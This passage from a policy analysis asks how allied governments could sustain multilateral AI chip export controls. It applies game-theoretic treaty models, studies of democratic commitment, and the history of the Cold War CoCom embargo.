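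Members can also renegotiate after a breach. All of them may gain by forgiving it and starting again, but a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Two patient states can still sustain full cooperation, but Barrett finds that there may be no credible set of punishments that sustains it among three or more. The problem is often worst when cooperation would bring the largest gains, because deterring free-riders then requires the harshest penalties.

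A treaty also has to give members a reason to stay. A state can usually withdraw legally after giving notice, so it can avoid penalties that apply only to members who cheat by leaving the treaty. Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to keep a country from leaving will also deter smaller violations.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, solved this problem unusually well. It threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The threat was believable because members worried that production would move to non-members and undo their efforts, and trade restrictions made this less likely. When Russia threatened not to comply, the members hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked. Rich members also helped pay poorer countries' costs, which made it fairer to penalise a country for staying out.

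Backfilling resembles leakage. If a country resells American AI chips to China, Washington can refuse to sell it more, which punishes the reseller and closes that route. Partners would find this threat more believable than a threat to abandon every control. It would be much less effective against South Korea, whose firms supply the memory that American AI chips need.

### Paying members to stay

A club benefit is something valuable that members receive and outsiders can be refused. Guaranteed chip supplies or early access to frontier models could serve as one, but published safety research can't, because anyone can read it. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club: members share something like a public good, each gains from membership after paying its dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at little expense, and none wants to leave.

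In the game, let membership bring a further benefit *s* in every round, which a defector loses from the next round on. Complying is now worth (*b* − *c* + *s*)/(1 − δ), and breaking the rule is worth *g* + *s*. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (*g* − (*b* − *c*))/(*g* + *s*).

With *s* = 4, the hesitant partner with *b* = 3.5 needs a δ of only 0.63 instead of 0.94. If the leading country cuts off compliant members half the time for reasons unrelated to their conduct, the benefit counts for only 2 and the threshold rises to 0.75. The table gives the lowest δ at which each kind of partner complies.

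| Security value *b* | No club benefit | Reliable benefit (*s* = 4) | Benefit withheld half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | never complies | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The last row matters most for a country such as India, which may see little security value in denying chips to China but can still benefit from membership. Its compliance then depends on whether the leader reliably delivers the promised benefits. Washington's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave partners a reason to trust such promises less.

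Nordhaus tested a club in a model of climate policy with 15 countries and regions. Members set a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without the tariff, no country joined. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other high-income countries are already members. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion a year if members charged outsiders a 4 percent tariff. About 70 percent of the difference comes from its gains from taxing the remaining outsiders' goods.

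Small tariffs are an unusually convenient penalty because they benefit the countries that impose them, at least in a model where outsiders don't retaliate. Most sanctions hurt both sides, as Nordhaus acknowledges. Refusing to sell chips to a customer normally means losing revenue, but it currently costs American designers relatively little because chips are scarce and another buyer will take them. If there were a glut, governments would find it harder to keep excluding customers. China could also retaliate against members, for instance by restricting rare earths, which would reduce the value of membership.

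Stricter requirements can reduce a club's membership. When the target carbon price was 100 dollars, most countries in the model preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. With medium tariffs, that target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of 50 dollars. Similarly, a control list that included fairly ordinary chips might drive away governments that would have accepted a list limited to the most advanced ones.

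Across the 40 combinations of carbon price and tariff that Nordhaus examined, the EU joined the climate club in 83 percent, Japan in 73 percent, the United States in 70 percent and India in 53 percent. India gained in all 40, including the nearly half in which it stayed out and benefited from other countries' efforts. These percentages reflect carbon emissions and trade, so they can't be used to predict who would join an AI club. But states could also stay out of an AI club and still enjoy any benefit that reaches outsiders, including whatever safety its chip controls produce.

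The leader also has to be careful about dividing the benefits. Suppose three members can share 300 units and a majority decides the split. If they start with 100 each, two of them can switch to 110, 110 and 80, and the third can then tempt one of those two with a better offer. No division is stable. Nordhaus avoids this by giving all members the same rule and ruling out side payments, apart from an exemption for very poor countries. Separate chip quotas for each country would invite such bargaining, while equal access for all members would limit it.

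### Why patience can delay agreement

A higher δ has always helped so far, but only because the partners had already agreed on a rule. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds the stage of choosing one. In this model, two states prefer different deals, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma to enforce the deal.

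A state gains more from securing the version of a deal it prefers when it expects the deal to last longer and cares more about the future. A patient state also loses less by waiting. So although patience makes a rule easier to enforce, it also encourages both states to bargain harder over what the rule should be.

In one worked example of Fearon's model, the better deal is worth about 20 percent more than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the model's slowest outcome, they take an average of one year to agree and have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within the first year. If they discount the future by 5 percent instead, the average delay doubles to two years, and the chance of agreeing in the first year falls to 39 percent.

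Trade negotiations offer some support for this theory. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon reasons that the two sides fought hard over the terms because they expected to be bound by them. The theory is less certain if governments can make intermediate offers, which might or might not bring immediate agreement.

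For chip controls, this suggests that a permanent treaty could be harder to agree on than one that members renew every few years. But a short agreement is harder to enforce, because members have less future cooperation to lose. The state that loses least if talks fail has the most bargaining power. The United States can restrict many foreign products on its own, so it can probably hold out longer than its partners. If it uses that power to get a lopsided deal, its partners will be more tempted to break the agreement.

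Governments that don't expect to be able to enforce a deal have little reason to bargain seriously. They may sign something vague, like the New Delhi Declaration, or nothing. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and arms talks were mostly for show. The superpowers agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance. Fearon warns that researchers who study only serious negotiations will see many quarrels about terms and few about cheating, because governments have already dropped the subjects on which they expected cheating.

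### High compliance with easy rules

High compliance proves little about a regime, though its defenders are likely to cite it. States choose their treaties, and they tend to avoid those they would have trouble keeping. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with an imagined school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts about as many mistakes at its school concerts as at those of a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have chosen easier music.

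Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their tariff example, two countries would each charge 100 percent without a treaty, and each values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating on a 5 percent reduction, but even the threat of endless retaliation can support a reduction of only about 37 percent. As the treaty becomes more demanding, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping it.

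The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose that a wider control list raises the first partner's net benefit, *b* − *c*, from 2 to 3 but doubles *g* from 8 to 16. The partner now needs a δ of 0.81 instead of 0.75, even though it would gain more from the wider list if everyone complied.

International fisheries agreements seem to have been mostly shallow. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* reports that most of them require little of their signatories. It quotes a 1984 assessment that all but one of the pre-1970 conservation agreements, the one on fur seals, had made little difference to the state of fisheries and wildlife.

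Legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states rarely cheat on purpose, and that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and better information. Some failures of export control fit this account, since a customs service with too few inspectors will miss smuggled chips even if its government is committed to the controls. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but object to assuming that it will stay good when the rules require more of states.

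Depth also varies among members. India could easily keep a promise never to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, because it makes none. The same promise would be expensive for the Netherlands. Both countries could have perfect compliance records, even though only the Netherlands had changed its behaviour.

### Where values enter

Values affect the calculation partly through *b*. Two governments with the same intelligence about China may disagree about how bad it would be for China to lead in AI, or about whether rich countries should ration technology at all. Values don't change how many sales ASML loses, but a government that shares Washington's outlook may accept that loss more readily, while one that doesn't may need compensation or a club benefit.

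Values also affect which rule each side prefers. In Fearon's model, the expected delay in reaching agreement grows with the distance between the two deals on offer. Halving that distance in the worked example above would cut the average wait from a year to a little under six months. This is another reason to leave bias in models out of a shared regime.

Trust is harder to put into a formula, but it affects how partners interpret an ambiguous shipment and whether they believe the leader's promises. The political scientist Lisa Martin found that states joined economic sanctions more readily when the leading country accepted costs itself. Distrust can also block the monitoring that would reduce it. When an American diplomat assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that arms inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev answered, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." A European AI developer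 might feel the same about American inspectors who want to examine its unreleased models, even though their governments are allies.

Some differences of purpose can strengthen an alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that allies contribute more when they have private reasons to. The EU and Japan have their own reasons to test frontier models, so they may pay for testing regardless of what the United States spends, and their partners can use the results. Private motives help less with chip controls, because a government's strongest private interest is often in making the sale.

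## Do democracies keep their international commitments better than other states?

A government that gives up chip sales to China this year is betting that its partners will still forgo theirs after their next elections. Even a small yearly risk that the shared regime will collapse can put off a hesitant partner, so it matters whether that risk is lower among democracies. Most of the evidence comes from military alliances and trade agreements, which resemble chip controls only in some respects.

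### Reasons to trust a democracy's promise

Democracies debate policy in public, so other governments can judge how much support a promise has before relying on it and notice later if officials stop keeping it. Cowhey (1993) studied the United States and Japan in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* and argued that domestic politics affects how well outsiders can monitor a country. If the great powers can't commit credibly to a regime, few other countries will give it more than token support.

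Democratic leaders may also lose support at home for breaking a promise abroad, which political scientists call an audience cost. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved more of an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had never made the threat. A 2011 study of real crises by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found much less of this effect, partly because the public cared more about the policy than about consistency. Audience costs are therefore probably best at holding leaders to promises that voters already supported.

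Elections might help democracies keep their commitments. Foreign governments can stop cooperating with a leader who cheats on an agreement and resume once voters have replaced that leader. A leader whom voters can easily remove has more to lose from this than a dictator does.

Legislatures, courts and civil servants also slow reversals. The political scientist Michaela Mattes (2023) gives examples in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*. President Trump wanted to lift sanctions on Russia in his first term, but Congress stopped him. A South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without a mandate from parliament.

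Leeds (1999) argued in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* that leaders' ability to commit depends on their states' domestic political institutions. She found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than mixed pairs, which suggests that similar institutions may matter as well as democratic ones.

### Reasons to doubt it

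An older view is that public opinion changes too easily for democracies to sustain commitments. Elections regularly bring in governments that did not make the promises they inherit. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, add that taking part in policymaking requires information that takes effort to get, which gives organised interests an advantage over ordinary voters. Each new government also has a reason to redirect benefits to its own supporters.

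Lobbying can also support a commitment. A common explanation of how international institutions influence states without enforcement power is that they mobilise domestic groups that want their government to comply. Stephen Chaudoin's objection, discussed on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2013), is that the groups that stand to lose from compliance will mobilise as well.

Many promises never pass through a legislature. A head of government can make an executive agreement without lawmakers' approval, and a successor can drop it the same way. Courts can also undo a commitment that governments want to keep, as the EU's top court did when it twice struck down transatlantic data agreements.

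### Signing trade agreements

In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) model how elections could encourage cooperation. In the model, leaders benefit from tariffs, for example because protected industries reward them, while most voters want lower tariffs. Voters see prices but can't tell whether a rise comes from tariffs or from a shock in the world economy, so they sometimes remove a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement helps because other members will complain publicly if the leader raises tariffs above the agreed level. If nobody complains, voters can blame the world economy for the price rise and keep the leader.

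Leaders value this protection more when elections matter more. Let σ (sigma) be the weight of elections, from 0 in a pure autocracy to 1 in a pure democracy, and let φ (phi) be the chance that voters would back the leader without an agreement. The leader then survives each election with probability σφ + (1 − σ). Suppose an agreement fixes tariffs at the level voters already had. If the leader earns *G* per term and values the next term at δ times the current one, signing is worth

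*G*/(1 − δ) − *G*/(1 − δ[σφ + (1 − σ)]).

With *G* = 1, δ = 0.8 and φ = 0.7, the leader of a pure democracy gains 2.73. A leader with σ = 0.2 gains 0.97, and a pure autocrat gains nothing.

The agreement in this example doesn't change any tariff. Even when an agreement does lower tariffs, the leader prefers to give up as little as possible. Some of the agreements that democracies readily sign may therefore be the shallow deals that Downs and colleagues warned about.

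Mansfield and colleagues tested the model on 223,568 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year between 1951 and 1992. Two strongly democratic states had a 0.57 percent chance of forming a preferential trade agreement in a given year, compared with 0.28 percent for a democracy and an autocracy and 0.13 percent for two autocracies. These estimates hold distance, economic size and several other influences constant. With a different measure of democracy, democratic pairs were about three times as likely as autocratic pairs to form an agreement, rather than about four times.

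That is a large effect on signing agreements, but the test does not show whether democracies kept them or whether voters punished leaders who broke them. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of agreement. Autocracies have signed bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, more often than democracies have, and seem to comply with them more.

### Why the alliance studies disagree

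Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies last longer than others. But the members of a long alliance have not necessarily kept their word. Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, therefore looked at how 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 had ended. Members violated 105, renegotiated 75 and let 47 run until they had served their purpose or reached their agreed end. Although nobody had broken those 47, they had the shortest average life.

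Democracy reduced the chance of a violation in this study, but the evidence on pairs of democracies is thin because they made up 7 percent of the sample, or about 21 alliances. The risk of an alliance ending early rose by 62 percent when the outside threat to either member fell substantially, and by 226 percent when either member formed a new alliance with an outsider. A comparable event for chip controls might be a member's rapprochement with China.

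Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that nondemocracies and major powers were more likely to violate their alliance treaties in wartime. Gartzke and Gleditsch instead looked at whether allies intervened, and found democracies less reliable.

Both results could be right, because an alliance may promise only consultation, or help only against a particular attacker, so an ally can stay out of a war without breaking its word. Among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to promise consultation instead of fighting, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to help. Democracies may therefore have a good record partly because they promise less.

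*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a newer study, estimates that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two hundred years. Reliability was lower after 1945, particularly in multilateral alliances, but a few closely related cases explain that drop. In a report, FFI, Norway's defence research institute, objects to using such tests to judge the United States, because wars between states have been rare since 1945 and alliances that deter an attack never enter the sample. The tests also ignore military help short of joining the war, so an ally that sent large amounts of weapons but no troops would count as having failed.

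### When a new government takes office

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 were more likely to end early when a new leader depended on different social groups from the last one. In nondemocracies, such changes were associated with decisions to end alliances early. Democracies also ended some alliances early, but these changes had no effect on the probability that they would do so.

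In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended the work to sanctions, trade and UN votes, using data on every country of more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. They argue that a democratic leader needs a large coalition to win, so successive leaders usually share many supporters and want similar things. Democracies were at least as stable as nondemocracies on alliances, sanctions and UN votes. The exception was trade, where democracies, like nondemocracies, were more likely to change policy when a new leader relied on different groups.

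Chip controls resemble trade policy more than an alliance treaty, because they determine which firms may sell to which customers, and those who lose out know it. The finding about alliances is therefore less reassuring for an AI regime than it looks. But controls also serve security, which might make them somewhat more stable than tariffs.

Mattes warned in 2023 that political polarisation could make democracies less consistent. Successive governments would no longer compete for the same voters in the middle, and some might reverse a policy simply because their opponents had introduced it. Weaker courts and legislatures would also make policies easier to reverse. She expected US policy on China to continue whoever won the 2024 election, because China would remain the main challenger to the United States.

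The second Trump administration has been a hard test of that expectation. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China went against it. The record number of American vote switches at the UN in 2025 is also relevant, since UN voting is one of the four policies that Leeds and Mattes studied. One administration can't overturn a pattern found in a century of data on many countries, but an AI regime would depend more on the United States than on an average democracy.

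### Leaving international organisations

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a brief for the United Nations University, counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. Departing states often wanted the institution to change, and many of them later returned. Leaving was usually costly. A threat to leave can therefore be part of a negotiation, and partners who treat it as final may give up too soon.

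Democracies also leave international organisations. Britain left the EU, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of all American memberships (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In January 2026, he withdrew the United States from a number of organisations and treaties by presidential memorandum.

An earlier study by the same two scholars, covering 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, pointed to geopolitics as the main cause. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a paper on domestic politics and withdrawal, also reports statistical evidence that states may leave when their preferences diverge from those of other members. Having only democracies as members would not protect an AI regime from such withdrawals.

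Leaving a formal organisation is usually visible. Many organisations require a period of notice, during which most states keep paying their dues. A member of an informal chip regime, however, could stay on the list of participants while its officials approved more licences.

### Informal rules and a few large firms

Gartzke and Gleditsch write that formal commitments leave democracies "most improved". They mean that a democracy gains more than other states from putting a promise into a treaty, because its informal promises are doubtful. About three quarters of the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied were ratified treaties. Evidence from such treaties probably overstates how well democracies would keep an informal understanding between ministries.

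The public complaint in the trade model would also work less well for chips. Trade agreements contain tariff rates that other members can check. Washington publishes its export rules but keeps individual licence applications confidential, so a partner may not know what to complain about. Voters also have less reason to listen, because higher tariffs raise the prices they pay, while a shipment of memory chips to China has no effect on them that they would notice. Companies such as Nvidia and ASML will follow every change in the rules.

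Some firms may lobby for compliance. American AI developers that are short of chips gain when fewer go to Chinese competitors, and a developer that already tests its models has a reason to want rivals to do the same. Governments could strengthen such groups by writing shared rules into national law. Congress protected the Russia sanctions from a president who opposed them, and a statute on chips would be harder to reverse than an instruction to licensing officials. It would also be harder to adjust as chips improved, and not every member's legislature would pass one.

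### Two democracies can want different things

These arguments hold even if democracies disagree with each other. In the model by Mansfield and colleagues, elections make a leader more willing to sign an agreement but don't affect what the other country wants. Many democracies after 1945 were also American allies with a common enemy, so it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation came from elections. The trade study, which accounts for alliances separately, finds that being allies nearly doubled two countries' odds of forming an agreement.

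India's elections don't bring its aims closer to Washington's. If Indian voters value strategic autonomy, a prime minister could gain support by refusing an American request to block a sale, and would face audience costs for complying. The same voters might hold the government to a promise they approved of, such as testing frontier models before release, especially if parliament had passed it into law. India could therefore be a dependable member of a regime that sets safety rules but a reluctant member of one that restricts sales.

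An autocracy that shares Washington's aims might be easier to recruit, but its cooperation would depend more on who was in power. A successor with different supporters would be more likely to end it early.

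## How did CoCom last forty-five years when its members disagreed?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran from November 1949 to March 1994, is the closest precedent for chip controls. It rested on an informal understanding between ministries, a kind of commitment that democracies are thought to keep poorly. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. They disagreed about the embargo's purpose for most of CoCom's existence, and some of their firms violated it. Not all members were democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship when it joined in 1952, and army officers ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974.

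### Three lists and a veto

CoCom's founders left so little on paper that the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted whether a written agreement had ever existed. Members agreed to follow licensing rules that they adopted unanimously. CoCom began operating in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and had 17 by 1989. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists did most of the work.

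CoCom members argued mainly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and seldom about the lists for weapons and nuclear materials. They embargoed the most sensitive industrial goods. They could sell some of the others up to a fixed quantity, and the rest in any quantity if they tracked how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom. The lists were secret, but anyone could work out most of the industrial list from the published American one, because it marked the items that only the United States controlled.

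A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception at CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the request by objecting. *Finding Common Ground*, a 1991 report by the US National Academies, points out that members could let a sale through without endorsing it, since approval required only that nobody object. A government could also overrule the committee by declaring that its national interest required the sale. A State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in the first 30 years. But governments kept some awkward sales away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

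Members rejected very few requests for exceptions to the embargo. They turned down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, with the United States objecting to 30 of those 31. The low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that the embargo was weak, since governments had little reason to submit requests they expected to fail. The growth in the value of approved exceptions is stronger evidence. It rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far more than inflation can explain. About half of the exceptions went to the United States, the member with the strictest national controls. American firms led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the approved value in 1977.

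CoCom's procedure required a government to tell its competitors about a sale before making it. This helped members trust one another, but it also let them interfere with one another's sales. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that countries blocked a rival's sale until they had a similar product of their own. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension, and the United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member.

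CoCom had no power to inspect or fine anyone, and in the 1980s it had a staff of about 14. Each government prosecuted its own firms under its own laws. Companies did some of the monitoring, because a firm that obeyed the rules had good reason to report a competitor that didn't.

### A military embargo or economic warfare?

In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the whole economy that supports an adversary's military. The United States leaned toward economic warfare whenever tension rose, as it did after the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Most European governments wanted a strategic embargo. They valued the jobs supported by trade with the East, and many hoped that trade would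 improve relations.

The American argument was hard to refute, since a richer Soviet Union could afford more weapons, but it was also hard to limit. According to a 1976 report for the Pentagon, described in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), even commercial computers should be controlled because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. That reasoning could justify controls on almost any modern product. When Washington tried to shift the emphasis from products to manufacturing know-how, other members replied that their laws didn't allow them to control know-how.

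American presidents also used controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually got the contract. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that licensing decisions should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union.

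The Europeans mostly got their way on the common list. By one count it grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, fell to 118 in July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Such counts are crude, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. The United States kept a longer list of its own. This cost American exporters sales, but it meant that reluctant members had to enforce only the rules they could accept.

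### The Battle Act of 1951

In the early years, the United States could put pressure on other members by threatening to cut their aid. In 1951 it gave Western Europe about $2.9 billion in economic and military aid, more than the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, which was about $1.8 billion. That October, Congress passed the Battle Act, which required the president to stop aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly damage American security.

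No president ever stopped aid under the Act. Stopping it would have weakened the armies facing the Soviet Union, so the threat had the weakness Barrett finds in most severe penalties. Presidents used the waiver instead, and a CoCom exception gave them a convenient reason to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that aid continued because of American policy, and that its continuation did not show that every ally had complied.

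Sales that required a waiver were easy to detect. The State Department published the country, product and value of each one in an annual report to Congress, and the prospect of being listed may have deterred some sales. The allies gained most, because they kept their aid and some of their trade. Washington got a longer common list, though the Korean War probably did more to lengthen it than the Act did. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, and the threat to cut off aid had lost most of its force, but CoCom continued for another 39 years.

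### Britain and the China list, 1957

During the Korean War, members set up a separate committee for China and applied a stricter list to it than to the Soviet Union. After the fighting stopped in 1953, British ministers saw little point in the stricter list, since China could get the same goods through Moscow. Japan also wanted the trade. When talks in Paris failed in the spring of 1957, Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union.

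The foreign secretary told the House of Commons about this defection, so nobody had to detect it. British exporters gained some orders, and China gained easier access to ordinary industrial goods. The harm to the United States was mainly political. President Eisenhower had privately doubted that the stricter list was worth defending, and he did not punish Britain. Most other members soon followed the British, while the United States kept its own near-total embargo on China.

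The separate China committee stopped functioning, but CoCom continued, and the following year its members agreed on the cut to 118 items. In the simple repeated game, partners respond to a breach by ending cooperation. CoCom's members did not want to do so because most of them agreed with Britain. Its action removed a rule that few governments supported, and the rules with majority support stayed in place.

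By 1979 the issue had reversed, and West German officials feared that CoCom would disintegrate if it treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union. Members adopted this more lenient treatment in 1985, at American suggestion, and CoCom again survived.

### The gas pipeline, 1982

In an earlier, smaller pipeline dispute, in November 1962, the United States wanted its allies to ban exports of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil line to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because Britain would have blocked it in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan also declined to stop their sales. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviet Union built more pipe factories of its own.

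The larger test came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan banned American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American firms' subsidiaries abroad and to European companies making equipment under American licences. This was extraterritorial control, a national rule applied to firms in other countries. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and honour their contracts.

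The Europeans openly honored their contracts, so there was again nothing to detect, and the Soviet Union got its pipeline. The American manufacturer Caterpillar lost an order for pipe-laying machines to Japan's Komatsu, a case of backfilling. The National Academies also found that the sanctions damaged long-standing commercial relationships and gave the United States a reputation as an unreliable supplier. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

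CoCom had never embargoed the pipeline equipment, so the Europeans were refusing an American rule rather than breaking a shared one. That is probably why the committee kept working. In January 1982 members had held their first high-level meeting since the 1950s. *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study, reports that they met again in 1983, while the allies still disagreed about the pipeline, and that in 1985 they approved the results of a full review of the lists.

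### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French

Lax enforcement in one CoCom country could give firms in another a reason to break the rules. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines. Some went to a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. French officials later said that the French machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

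Detection was slow. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's trade ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The case became a scandal only in 1987, after American intelligence connected the machines with quieter Soviet submarines. The sellers earned roughly $17 million from the machines. NATO may have needed to spend billions to track the submarines as well as it had before, although some analysts doubted this because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

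The penalties were severe by CoCom's standards. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Japanese courts convicted two Toshiba Machine employees, and Japan raised the maximum penalties for illegal exports. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years and the Toshiba parent company from most US government contracts. Such sanctions were a more credible threat than ending the embargo, because they hurt the sellers without giving the Soviet Union anything. Toshiba also earned far more in the United States than its subsidiary had earned in Leningrad. The Norwegian police investigation also uncovered sales by the French toolmaker Forest-Liné, and four of its executives were arrested.

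CoCom strengthened its rules after the affair. In January 1988 a working group began to define what an effective national licensing and enforcement system needed. In June 1990 members promised to meet the whole standard by April 1991. But they insisted that their measures need only be equally effective, not identical. The National Academies observed that this left judgments about any one country's weaknesses subjective.

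### How much got through?

The best evidence on Soviet purchasing comes from the Farewell papers, internal Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in 1981. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of export control. This is the controlled share of what the Soviets got, not the share of controlled goods that escaped, though commentators sometimes treat it as a leakage rate. The same sources suggest that Soviet agencies met only about a third of their requirements in a given year. By other intelligence estimates, illegal purchases cost at least twice the market price. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academies report, concludes that the controls slowed the Soviets and raised their costs but rarely stopped them completely.

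Estimates of the military effect vary. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10-12 years in the mid-1970s to 4-6 years in the mid-1980s. The National Academies put the Soviet Union 5-10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not think it was catching up. Both findings can be true, since microelectronics was a favourite Soviet target.

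The Pentagon also studied 79 rejected export applications and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year. The National Academies gave this estimate little weight because the Pentagon's experts had not checked whether the Soviets could have obtained the technology elsewhere or used it.

The Soviet lag may also have had causes other than CoCom. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and new equipment disrupted production. Buyers at one plant asked a British supplier to rewrite its manual to specify which way to turn a valve, how many times, and that it should be turned with both hands. Lind and Mastanduno argue that this economic system held the Soviet Union back more than the embargo did. By contrast, a Jamestown Foundation (2023) paper calls the controls successful, though it adds that they worked better because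 the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West.

An appendix to the 1987 study by the consultant William Finan estimated that the controls reduced American companies' sales by $9.3 billion and eliminated 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The lost sales equaled about 2.6 percent of all US exports that year. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw the controls, denounced the report.

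Much of this cost fell on trade with non-Communist countries, which accounted for 90 percent of individual licence applications. Of 170 companies the National Academies surveyed, 52 percent said the controls had cost them sales in the previous year, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier. The survey concentrated on industries such as electronics and aircraft, so it doesn't represent American exporters in general.

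### Did the leader pay its share?

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of 99 cases, Lisa Martin found that states join sanctions more readily when the leading country bears costs and when an international institution has called on its members to take part. She reasoned that a leader that bears costs shows it will not abandon its partners halfway, and that governments hesitate to defy an institution whose other benefits they value.

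The result on institutions probably overstates their effect somewhat, because they tend to endorse measures that many governments already support. CoCom also differed from most sanctions, which aim to change a government's behaviour, in that it tried to limit what the Soviet Union could build. Still, Martin's finding on costs matches CoCom's history fairly well. During the pipeline dispute, the British noticed that Washington was asking Europeans to give up industrial contracts while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, as American firms sought more exceptions, other members asked for more too, and some ignored CoCom altogether.

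The costs a leader bears help persuade its partners only if they believe it is bearing them. The $9.3 billion in lost sales suggests that the United States did bear large costs, but its partners saw American licensing rules delaying their own exports and often assumed the purpose was commercial. The National Academies found no substantive evidence for this suspicion, but found that it was widespread in Europe and Asia and made cooperation harder.

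### Why it lasted and why it ended

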